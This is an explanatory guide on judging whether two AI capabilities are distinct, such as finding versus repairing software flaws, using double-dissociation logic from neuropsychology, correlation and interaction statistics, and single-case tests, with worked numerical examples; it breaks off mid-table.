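# How to show that two AI capabilities are distinct

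## What it means for two capabilities to be distinct

AI systems often do well on one kind of task and badly on another, and researchers may then call the two abilities "dissociable", "separable" or simply distinct. These terms come partly from the study of brain damage. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic. The terms have no agreed meaning for AI systems. Researchers who report two distinct abilities may have compared two averages, followed a statistical pattern across dozens of models, retrained one model, or traced the circuits inside it. These methods address different questions, and evidence from one seldom settles the question addressed by another.

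### What turns on the answer

In cybersecurity, the two capabilities are offense, which means breaking into computer systems, and defense, which means protecting them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) starts from the premise that "the same capabilities" serve a security team that fixes a flaw and an attacker who exploits it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore blocks most cyber work in its generally available models and offers vetted professionals three tiers of wider access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* shares the premise and argues for equipping defenders before advanced offensive capabilities spread. If offense and defense were distinct capabilities, developers could restrict access by task instead of by user, as Anthropic did to a degree with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. SecurityWeek reported that the model could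 search source code for flaws, but that Anthropic blocked it from generating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

Another pair of capabilities is persuading others and resisting bad advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) call the second one vigilance, the ability to tell which information to use and which to discard. Vigilance matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and encounter advice from strangers, for instance when they decide whether to accept a proposed change to a codebase. If persuasion and vigilance were one skill, a company could expect a persuasive model to be hard to fool, but training a model to be harder to fool might also make it a better manipulator. If they are distinct, the company needs to test and train vigilance separately.

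The last pair, capability and propensity, is of a different kind. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, under stated conditions of prompting, tools and effort. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that the company trained both to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope that researchers set, which treats capability and propensity as separate targets. Law has so far relied on capability. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" (quoted in Kearns, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). How well such a rule identifies dangerous models depends on how well a model's capabilities predict its behavior. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) assumes that knowing a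 task's demands and a system's capabilities is not enough to predict what the system will do.

### From a score to a capability

Researchers have to infer a capability from a system's score on a test, and that score also reflects the test's format and chance. Kearns compares capabilities to psychological constructs such as openness to experience, which cannot be measured directly the way height can.

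Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Testing this requires choosing the questions and deciding what counts as success. Their example is a test of whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If every vase in the test comes from the Yuan dynasty, a perfect score is informative about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. The same model may also score differently when settings, tools, or budgets for queries or text change, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list these among the things an evaluator should report.

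Statisticians call a quantity of this sort a latent variable: one that they never see and estimate from the measurements it influences. For one ability and one test, the simplest model that Kearns discusses comes down to

x = Lf + e

where x is the score, f the latent ability, L the strength with which the test responds to it, and e the error. Take a model with an ability of 50 and ignore the error. On a test where L is 1.6 it scores 80, and on a test where L is 0.8 it scores 40. One ability has produced both numbers. So when a model gets 80% on a test of finding flaws and 40% on a test of repairing them, it may only have met a harder test.

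A question's difficulty is hard to judge by reading it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers to them. NIST, the US standards agency, summarized that work in *New Report*, which gives results for 22 models on a set of hard science questions. The difficulty that the question writers had assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a related method. Annotators rate the demands of each question, and the researchers infer a profile of a model's abilities from its successes and failures at different levels of demand.

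Benchmark scores depend partly on chance. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly might have managed 76 or 85 on another hundred like them. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is what claims about capabilities nearly always concern. Intervals for the wider population are larger, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

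Chance also makes comparisons between models less precise. A score's reliability is the share of its variance between models that is not measurement noise. If the scores in a cohort (the set of models a study compares) have a variance of 100, and noise accounts for 20 of that, the reliability is 0.8.

### Four claims in one word

The least demanding claim is that the average scores differ, which can be true even when one score determines the other. Suppose five models score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 on finding flaws and, in the same order, 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30 on repairing them. The averages are 80 and 40, but each model's repair score is exactly 40 points below its finding score. Equal averages are similarly weak evidence that two capabilities are the same. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and one on the validity of arguments.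 On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and their results varied more between questions.

A stronger claim is that the scores vary separately across models. The usual measure is the correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. In the example, the correlation is +1. If the two best models swap repair scores, and the two worst do the same, it drops to 0.8. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If the best model's original repair score rises from 50 to 95, the rank correlation stays at 1, but the ordinary correlation falls to 0.84 because the points no longer lie on a line.

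The ranking of models can be much more stable than their average scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous test of image classification, by collecting new pictures with the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. These results give no reason to think that classifying the new pictures is a separate ability.

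Two scores may vary independently across models even when it is impossible to change one without changing the other. For example, a model's score on a bug-finding test might equal its skill at reading code plus its readiness to guess, because the test doesn't penalize false alarms. Its score on a repair test might equal the same reading skill minus its readiness to guess, because a bad guess breaks the program. Changing either trait alone would then change both scores.

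| Model | Reading skill | Readiness to guess | Finding score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 50 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| R | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| S | 70 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

The scores in the last two columns have a correlation of exactly zero. But training that improves reading raises both scores, and training that makes a model more cautious lowers one and raises the other. An engineer who wanted to change only one score would have to change both reading ability and caution by matching amounts.

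Whether one ability can be changed without the other is therefore a separate question, which requires an experiment to answer. ITPro reported that Anthropic, while training Claude Opus 4.7, experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would not show that the two abilities use different mechanisms inside the model. Suppose finding and repairing use the same mechanism, but finding needs it at strength 4 and repairing needs it at strength 9. Damage that weakens the mechanism from 10 to 7 would ruin repairing and leave finding intact.

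The remaining claim is that different internal mechanisms produce the two abilities. Kisako and colleagues tested this for language and arithmetic in five models. For each task, they extracted a circuit, the small set of internal connections that contribute most to the right answer. They measured how far the circuits overlapped and whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Sums in digits and sums in words relied on similar circuits. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it relied on a different circuit, so the input alone did not determine which circuit the models used. Grammar and arithmetic circuits were largely separate.

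The four claims are not ordered so that establishing the strongest establishes the rest. Two abilities with separate circuits can still improve together in every new model, because developers make models larger and everything improves at once. Kearns finds that size predicts scores so strongly that statistical estimates of "capabilities" can end up measuring size instead. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in testing the hypothesis that language models use shared resources to work out what people believe and what they mean by their words. A correlation between these two abilities across models would fit the hypothesis, but it would also appear if both merely depended on general language skill, so the study checks whether one ability predicts the other better than general language skill does.

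Which claim a person should ask for depends partly on what a capability is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasts two views. On the causal view, a capability must exist inside the system and produce its scores, so evidence about mechanisms is decisive. The other view defines a capability by its relations to other abilities, so the pattern of correlations across models largely settles whether two names refer to different capabilities. Freiesleben prefers the second view for language models because research on their internals has so far isolated mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviors such as addition.

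For practical decisions, the purpose often determines what "distinct" needs to mean, without any theory. A regulator who wants to skip a second test needs to know whether scores on the two tests vary separately. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities but keep its ability to repair them needs to change one without changing the other, which may be possible even if both rely on the same circuits.

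### "Not identical" and "independent"

Two abilities are identical, for measurement purposes, if a perfect test of one would also be a perfect test of the other. They are independent if knowing a model's level of one doesn't help predict its level of the other. Most pairs fall in between, like height and weight in people. Many papers show that two abilities are not identical and then discuss them as if they were independent.

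A correlation below 1 between two tests is not enough to show that they measure different abilities. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, will correlate at only about 0.8, because noise in each test lowers the correlation. Nor does a correlation of zero establish that scores are independent. If three models score 1, 2 and 3 on one test and 5, 9 and 5 on another, the correlation is zero, though the first score fully determines the second.

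Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, tested 45 models on 13 document tasks, including transcription, summary and questions about charts. The average correlation between tasks was +0.66. It fell to +0.09 after the researchers statistically removed each model's overall quality, and they describe the scores as "largely uncorrelated". Someone choosing among the 45 models can still expect one that excels at a given task to do well at most others, except when comparing models of equal overall quality. An average near zero can also include pairs of tasks whose correlations are far from zero. In the same data, transcription trades off against extracting meaning, so those two abilities are related.

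Robinson and colleagues had less data. They tested six models in three settings, first alone and then with malicious advice from a second model. Across the 18 pairs of scores, the correlation between doing well alone and doing well under bad advice was 0.28, with a p-value of 0.25, and they call performance "dissociable" from vigilance. The p-value means that if the true correlation were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for a link, but it is not evidence that there is none. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these numbers runs from about −0.2 to +0.66, so the data are consistent with no correlation and with one as strong as the raw correlation between the document tasks.

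Failing to find a correlation is stronger evidence of independence when a study has more statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With 18 pairs, a true correlation of 0.5 would pass the usual significance threshold (a p-value below 0.05) only a little more than half the time. When comparing models, Gabburo and colleagues treated a result as reportable only if they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points. Researchers who claim that two capabilities are independent likewise need to decide beforehand how large a correlation would matter, and their confidence interval has to be narrow enough to exclude every correlation that would.

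## Double dissociation and how to test for it

Neurologists have long studied what people lose after a brain injury to learn how the mind is organized. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the principle of double dissociation to the French physician Bouillaud, who proposed in 1825 that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt either one alone. Later that century, Paul Broca described patients who understood speech but could hardly produce it, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little. According to Glymour's *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), researchers in this tradition wanted to match each disorder with a damaged part of the brain and to infer from the disorders how a normal mind is put together.

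In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes how the American psychologist Karl Lashley complicated the first aim with experiments on rats, published in 1930. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when Lashley destroyed one particular area of the cortex, but they lost a maze habit when he destroyed that area or any other of the same size. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's performance in a complex maze, though rats still managed a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex.

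Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined double dissociation in 1955, argued that even if the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not serve vision specifically. Sight might only be more vulnerable than touch to damage in that area. Better evidence would include a second patient, with damage in a different place, who has trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight.

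### Why one case is weak evidence

In a single dissociation, one ability is low and another is not. This doesn't prove that the abilities are distinct, because two tasks may draw on the same resource in different amounts. By Lashley's figures, a rat that has lost 30% of its cortex should fail in the complex maze and manage the simple one, but that wouldn't show that it has two separate maze abilities. The psychologist Tim Shallice, who set out this argument in detail in his 1988 book, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so slight damage to a single reading system could explain the patient's problem.

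If finding and repairing software flaws use the same mechanism, and repairing needs it to be stronger, a model may be able to find flaws but not repair them. A model that could repair flaws but not find them would rule out this explanation, because a mechanism too weak for finding flaws would also be too weak for repairing them.

One ability may also be a prerequisite for the other. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not form long-term memories of new events. Under this theory, long-term memory required short-term memory and some further process, and HM had lost only the further process.

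After a severe head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. Davies reports that when Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about the case, he called it "theoretically impossible". It did not fit the theory that information reaches long-term memory only through the short-term store, and psychologists came to favor theories with a route that bypasses that store. The AI equivalent of HM would be a model that finds flaws but cannot repair them, as one would expect if repair requires finding plus some further skill. The equivalent of KF would be a model that repairs flaws when someone points them out but misses them when searching alone.

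### What the opposite case has to look like

Two cases can look like opposites and still differ only in how much of one resource they have. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients, one who has kept 75% of some capacity and one who has kept 30%. On task A, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On task B, small losses have almost no effect, but large ones are ruinous. With scores added for illustration, the results might be:

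| | Capacity left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 does better on B than on A, and Patient 2 shows the reverse. But Patient 1 also beats Patient 2 on both tasks, as expected if Patient 1 has more of the resource.

Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task, requiring one to do better on A and the other to do better on B. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers the score on either task. Suppose the patients have amounts R₁ and R₂ of the resource, and the functions f and g convert an amount into a score on A and on B. If R₁ is at least as large as R₂, then f(R₁) is at least f(R₂) and g(R₁) is at least g(R₂), so the second patient cannot be ahead on either task. Some one-system explanations remain possible, such as partial damage to two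 components that both tasks use in different proportions.

HM and KF pass the test because HM had better short-term memory and KF had better long-term memory. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* compares two patients with reading problems who very probably pass it too. KT read every made-up word correctly but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. The comparison on real words is not exact, because WB's 90% also includes words with regular spellings.

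Shallice also graded dissociations by their size and by how the patient's performance compares with normal. In a trend dissociation, a patient does worse on one task than on another, but not dramatically. In a strong dissociation, the patient is below normal on both tasks and far worse on one of them. In a classical dissociation, the patient is within the normal range on one task and well below it on the other. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, argues that relying on strong and classical cases reduces the risk of being misled by differences in the resources that tasks need.

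Calling a dissociation classical does not remove that risk. Davies points out that two patients can each show a classical dissociation, in opposite directions, without differing significantly from each other on both tasks. If the normal range begins at 70 on both tasks, a patient who scores 71 on one and 69 on the other is "normal" on the first and "impaired" on the second, even though the scores are almost the same. To exclude a shared resource, comparing the two patients with each other matters more than checking whether either falls in the normal range.

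### Two models in place of two patients

AI researchers can apply this design by looking for two models with opposite profiles, or for two interventions on one model that have opposite effects. Interventions, such as retraining a model or disabling parts of it, are closer to the neurological cases because they damage the model. Opposite profiles are easier to look for, since a table of benchmark scores is enough, but such models lack some of what makes patients informative.

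According to Davies, neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people share the same basic mental architecture, and that an injury can remove components but not add any. Under those assumptions, HM and KF are evidence about one kind of system that both men had before they lost different parts of it. Two AI models from different developers may never have been alike. One may have learned mostly from code and the other mostly from conversation, and neither has lost anything. Opposite profiles can therefore show that two scores vary separately across models, but they are poor evidence that an engineer could change one ability in a given model without changing the other. They are even weaker evidence about mechanisms, because Teuber's definition required damage in two different places, and scores don't identify locations within a model.

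AI models have no normal range. A neuropsychologist can compare a patient with healthy people, but the only controls for a model are other models, which researchers have to choose. Bates and colleagues warn against controls who hardly ever make mistakes, because their scores vary too little to show how the two tests are related. A benchmark on which every current model scores 98% has the same problem.

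Judging a single model requires controls, because a raw gap between its two scores may only mean that one test is harder. Shallice's comparison between cases avoids this problem. If one model scores higher on A and the other scores higher on B, each comparison is between scores on the same test, so the relative difficulty of the tests does not matter.

The tests should still be as similar as possible in everything except the ability of interest. In *Human Memory and the Medial Temporal Region of the Brain*, Corsi used two learning tasks with identical designs, one verbal and one non-verbal. Patients with damage to the left temporal lobe did badly on the verbal task and normally on the other, and patients with damage to the right temporal lobe showed the reverse. The tasks' shared design could not explain this result. If we compare a multiple-choice test of finding flaws with a repair test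 that requires working code, the difference in format could explain the result.

### Testing the difference itself

An effect that is statistically significant on one test and not on the other does not establish a dissociation, though researchers often report it as support for one. Suppose one model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about finding flaws and a second model answers 66. On 100 questions about repair, they get 54 and 46. The first model's 14-point lead on finding is significant (p ≈ 0.02), while its 8-point lead on repair is not (p ≈ 0.26). These results do not show that the first model is better at finding flaws but not at repairing them.

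But the two leads differ by only 6 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 points. The p-value for the difference is about 0.5, so the data are compatible with the first model having exactly the same advantage on both tests. The error comes from treating p-values on either side of 0.05 as opposite findings, when a small change in the data could move either one across that threshold.

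The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made the general point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). *Erroneous Analyses of Interactions in Neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) examined 513 articles from five leading journals for the mistake. Of the articles that needed to compare two effects, 78 tested the difference and 79 relied on one effect being significant and the other not.

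A claim that two models dissociate needs a statistical test of whether the gap between them differs from one task to the other, which is called an interaction. A double dissociation also requires each model to lead on a different task by more than chance would explain. If the first model led by 30 points on finding and by 5 on repair, the interaction would be significant, but both leads could come from the first model having more of one resource that both tasks use.

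### One model against a small control group

The conventional rule for a classical dissociation had the same weakness. It required a patient to be impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other, but it didn't require a test of the difference between the two scores. If a patient's true level is exactly at the cut-off on both tasks, chance is equally likely to push each score above or below it. When the errors on the two tasks are unrelated, the scores will therefore fall on opposite sides of the cut-off half the time. Under this rule, half of such patients would count as having a dissociation, even though their two deficits are equal.

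Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, used simulation to measure how often the criteria for a dissociation produce false positives. They simulated patients with equal deficits on two tasks, so any dissociation found was false. In the worst scenario, 55.1% of these patients met the conventional criteria for a strong or classical dissociation.

The criteria that Crawford and Garthwaite favor also require the gap between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the same gap in the controls. For a classical dissociation, the patient must have an unusual gap and score significantly below the controls on one task but not the other. For a strong dissociation, the patient must have an unusual gap and score significantly below the controls on both tasks. In simulations of classical dissociations, the added requirement kept false positives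 low among healthy people and at an acceptable level among patients with equal deficits. The conventional rule had high error rates for both groups.

The test of the gap can be used with few controls, which makes it attractive for AI research. When the two tests use the same scale, the formula is

t = (a − b) / √[(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) × (n + 1)/n]

where a and b are the new model's distances from the controls' average on tests A and B, s_A and s_B are the controls' standard deviations (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average), r is the correlation between the controls' two scores, and n is the number of controls. The expression in round brackets that begins with s_A² is the variance of the controls' own gaps between A and B. The factor (n + 1)/n allows for uncertainty about the controls' averages. Researchers compare the result with a t distribution with n −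 1 degrees of freedom, which sets a higher threshold when there are fewer controls.

Suppose ten control models have a standard deviation of 10 points on both tests, and their scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.8. A new model scores 12 points above average on A and 2 points below average on B, so its gap is 14 points.

- The variance of the controls' gaps is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40.
- Multiplying by 11/10 gives 44, and the square root of 44 is 6.63.
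- The test statistic is t = 14/6.63 = 2.11, with 9 degrees of freedom.

The result falls short of the two-sided 5% threshold of 2.26, with a p-value of about 0.06. The gap would have had to be about 15 points to reach it. Treating the ten controls as the entire population of models would have meant dividing 14 by the square root of 40 to get 2.21, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 and would have led to a claim of dissociation. Even so, a gap this large would be fairly rare among models like the controls, and a larger control group might have made the result clearer.

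Neither of the new model's scores is unusual on its own. Being 12 points above average on A gives a t of only 1.14. The gap between the two scores comes close to significance because models that do well on A usually do well on B too. With the same scores, the gap's t would rise to 2.98, which is clearly significant, if the correlation were 0.9, and fall to 0.94 if it were zero.

Bates and colleagues compared definitions of dissociation in two large groups of patients from a hospital in Rome, using pairs of tests with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. They found that definitions that ignored the correlation could miss many dissociated patients, especially when the two tests were highly correlated. An unreliable test instead makes false dissociations more likely, because its noise creates gaps between scores by chance.

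If the tests use different scales, researchers first have to divide each score by the controls' standard deviation on that test. With few controls, those standard deviations are rough estimates, and the simple formula does not account for that. Crawford and Garthwaite developed the Revised Standardized Difference Test for this situation.

AI researchers probably don't need to require a deficit. Crawford and Garthwaite question whether distinguishing strong from classical dissociations is useful in practice, because in most of their scenarios patients with a strong dissociation were more likely to be classified as having a classical one. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and proposes that a dissociation logically requires only a significant difference between the tasks. In simulations, this simpler criterion detected more real dissociations and kept false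 positives under control. The criterion also suits AI models, since a model that scores below the average of its competitors does not have a deficit in any medical sense.

A double dissociation requires a second model with the opposite gap. Suppose this model scores 9 points below average on A and 7 above on B. Its t is −16/6.63 = −2.41, which passes the threshold. The first model's gap still doesn't, so only one of the two gaps is established.

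The two models also have to be compared with each other. They differ by 21 points on A and 9 points on B, in opposite directions. If each test has 100 questions and the average score is 50%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points between two models on one test, so only the lead on A is clear. With 400 questions per test, the typical chance difference would drop to about 3.5 points, and a 9-point lead on B would be significant. More questions make this comparison more precise, but controls are still needed to judge how unusual either profile is.

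### Choosing the cases after seeing the scores

All these tests assume that the researcher chose the models and the pair of tests before looking at the results. A researcher who instead searches a large table of scores for an extreme pair will often find one.

Suppose 45 models take two tests and no model has an unusual profile. At the 5% threshold, about two of them will still show a significant gap between the tests. If the results are independent, about 46% of such studies would find at least one significant gap in each direction. The number of false cases grows quickly with more tests. Gabburo and colleagues studied 45 models on 13 document tasks, which allows 78 pairs of tasks and 3,510 combinations of a model and a pair. About 175 of those combinations would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

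The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 models judged against the ten controls in the worked example, this raises the threshold from 2.26 to about 4.7 and the gap a model needs from 15 points to about 31. Few real differences between models would be large enough to pass.

Testing the selected models again on new questions is usually better. If luck produced part of an extreme gap, the gap will tend to shrink. But some gaps will persist, because a few models in any group really do have rare profiles. A patient's injury gives researchers a reason to think that a rare profile has a special cause. They can get a comparable reason for models by predicting before the test which model will lead on which ability, for example because one developer trained its model to write exploits and another trained its model to repair code.

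## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

HM and KF led psychologists to conclude that short-term and long-term memory rely on partly separate mechanisms. The two patients' scores do not establish this by themselves. The full argument has five premises, the first three of which Davies describes as working assumptions of neuropsychology:

1. The mind consists of components that work somewhat independently.
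2. All healthy minds have the same components.
3. Damage can weaken or remove components but cannot add any, and the rest go on working as before.
4. One patient does badly on task A but not on task B, and another does badly on B but not on A.
5. No such pair would occur if both tasks used the same components.

If all five premises are true, at least one component serves A but not B, and at least one serves B but not A. The fourth premise is an observation that researchers can check with suitable statistics, but the other four are open to dispute.

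### Assumptions about minds and damage

In *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone use reading disorders to argue that anyone who assumes the mind consists of components has already assumed much of what a double dissociation is supposed to prove. To isolate a component, researchers look for a "pure" case, a patient whose only problem lies in that component. But the researchers' theory of which components exist determines which other problems disqualify a patient. Van Orden and colleagues argue that rival theories therefore never agree on which cases are pure, and that the search for purer ones keeps splitting the mind into more components. AI researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether to exclude a model that failed a repair test because it couldn't operate the test's tools.

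The second premise fails for AI models from different developers, and it may not be quite true of people either. In one theory that Davies discusses, readers pronounce words by two routes, one directly from spelling to sound and one through meaning. David Plaut proposed that healthy people differ in how much they rely on each route, so the same injury could leave one person able to read irregular words and another unable to. Max Coltheart, who defends a rival theory, calls this explanation unfalsifiable. Researchers often have no independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury. AI researchers can avoid this problem by damaging identical copies of one model.

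Workarounds complicate the third premise. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines people who stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. This is a double dissociation, even though both tasks normally use the same hand and legs. Davies points out that a workaround need not break the premise, because the patient may only be using intact components in a new way. The workaround still makes the scores a poor guide to how people normally do the tasks.

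### Opposite failures in one system

The fifth premise has the clearest counterexamples. In Chater's simplest case, A and B share all their components except two tiny ones, one used only for A and one only for B. Damage to either can ruin one task and spare the other, so the double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme. Chater compares this to one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. An observer who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

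In this case the argument's literal conclusion is true, since each task has a component of its own. But it doesn't follow that the two tasks have separate mechanisms from start to finish. Suppose that finding and repairing software flaws differ only in the last step, which is writing a report for one and writing a patch for the other. A developer could block one ability and spare the other by disabling only that ability's last step. But nearly everything the blocked ability needs would still be in place, and a little retraining might restore it.

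Another of Chater's examples shows that even the literal conclusion doesn't follow. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin but can still put the shot, while another has blisters from the shot but can still throw the javelin. Both events use the whole hand but press hardest on different parts of it, so no part has to be used in only one event.

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, tried the inference on an electronic circuit whose design they knew. The circuit has seven logic gates and receives a stream of *a*'s and *b*'s. In one mode it repeats each letter as it arrives, and in the other it holds one letter and ignores the rest. Of the 30 lesions they report, 5 destroyed only repeating, 9 destroyed only holding, and 16 destroyed both. From this double dissociation, a neuropsychologist might wrongly infer that the circuit has one component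 for repeating, one for holding and a switch between them. Its actual components are one part that admits or blocks the input and another that stores the latest letter, and both tasks use both parts.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reached a similar result with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The network learned to read 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Forward connections produced a first approximation of a word's meaning, and a loop of connections refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the loop and depended less on the forward connections.

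No part of Plaut's network dealt only with abstract words or only with concrete ones, yet damage to different connections impaired one kind more than the other. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the units that refined the meaning impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Bullinaria cites two patients with the same contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

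Bullinaria considers this a dispute about terminology, because the two damaged sites do different jobs and some theorists might call them modules. Either way, the double dissociation was good evidence that the network had two parts with different roles, but misleading about what the roles were. Similarly, if one intervention weakened a language model's attacks on computer systems and another weakened its defense of them, the two targeted sites could have different roles without either being specific to attack or defense.

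### Random damage

Plaut's two kinds of damage were in different places, but Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained opposite cases from a single kind of damage. Their network learned the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 1,065 damaged versions of one trained network, each time removing a random 3% of its connections, and expressed each version's scores as a percentage of the undamaged network's.

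For each type of word, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve, with moderate impairment the most common result. Scores on different types of word were only partly correlated, so some versions lost many irregular nouns but few regular verbs, and others did the reverse, although the damage was equally severe. Juola and Plunkett conclude that some double dissociations are only the tails of a bell curve. Neurologists see many patients with head injuries and publish the unusual cases, so the published cases would come mostly from the tails.

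One weakness of the demonstration is that the network got only 20 irregular nouns right before any damage, so each noun it then lost lowered its score by 5 percentage points. Scores on so few words would vary widely in any system. Small networks can also produce double dissociations that larger ones do not, as Bullinaria shows. In a small network, a single connection can dominate a unit's output, so removing it has a large and arbitrary effect. When Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, the double dissociations were replaced by single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones.

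Bullinaria later produced a double dissociation in a network large enough to avoid this problem, but had to show it the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones during training, so that frequency offset irregularity. Light damage then mostly destroyed regular items, while heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Bullinaria also had to combine two types of damage to get a full crossover, in which each damaged network beat the other on one kind of item. Real languages may contain a similar balance, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often.

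### What remains of the argument

These counterexamples show that the fifth premise does not hold as a strict rule. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never relied on such a rule, because no science deduces its theories from data. Researchers look for the best explanation of the evidence, and a double dissociation can favor one explanation over another without proving it. Lawrence Weiskrantz had called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Alan Baddeley took the same position in *Double Dissociations: Not Magic, but Still Useful* (2003).

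Davies expresses the idea with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the double dissociation if there are two mechanisms, divided by its probability if there is only one. Davies takes the second probability from a larger version of the random-damage experiment, in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow (2006) tested 13,720 damaged copies of a network. On their strictest definition, an intact ability kept at least 95% of its original level and an impaired one fell to 50% or less. Regular verbs were intact and irregular ones impaired in 126 copies, and the reverse was true in one copy. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × 126 × 1 / 13,720², or about 1.3 in a million.

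Suppose a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs would produce a double dissociation once in 10,000 tries. Observing one would then multiply the odds in favor of two routes by about 77. If earlier evidence had favored a single route by 1,000 to 1, the odds would still favor a single route by about 13 to 1.

This calculation applies only to a pair that researchers came across at random. The 13,720 copies contain 126 qualifying pairs, so anyone who searched them all would find one, even though the network has a single route.

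The imbalance between 126 cases and one is also informative. Plunkett and Bandelow note that single-route accounts, unlike accounts with separate modules, predict that one of the two dissociations will be more common. AI researchers who compare many models, or many damaged copies of one model, should therefore report how many show each dissociation as well as the clearest pair.

### How the scale can create an interaction

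Statistical tests for a dissociation usually look for an interaction, a gap between two cases that differs from one task to another. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that many interactions depend on the scale used to measure success.

Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster under one condition than under another. The experimenter measures the proportion of correct answers but wants to infer the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the scores to that quality. With two of them, quality declined faster in the condition where scores fell faster. With the third, it declined equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, it declined faster in the other condition.

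The same problem affects benchmark scores. Suppose two models take an easy test of finding flaws and a hard test of repairing them:

| | Finding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, correct answers | 96% | 80% |
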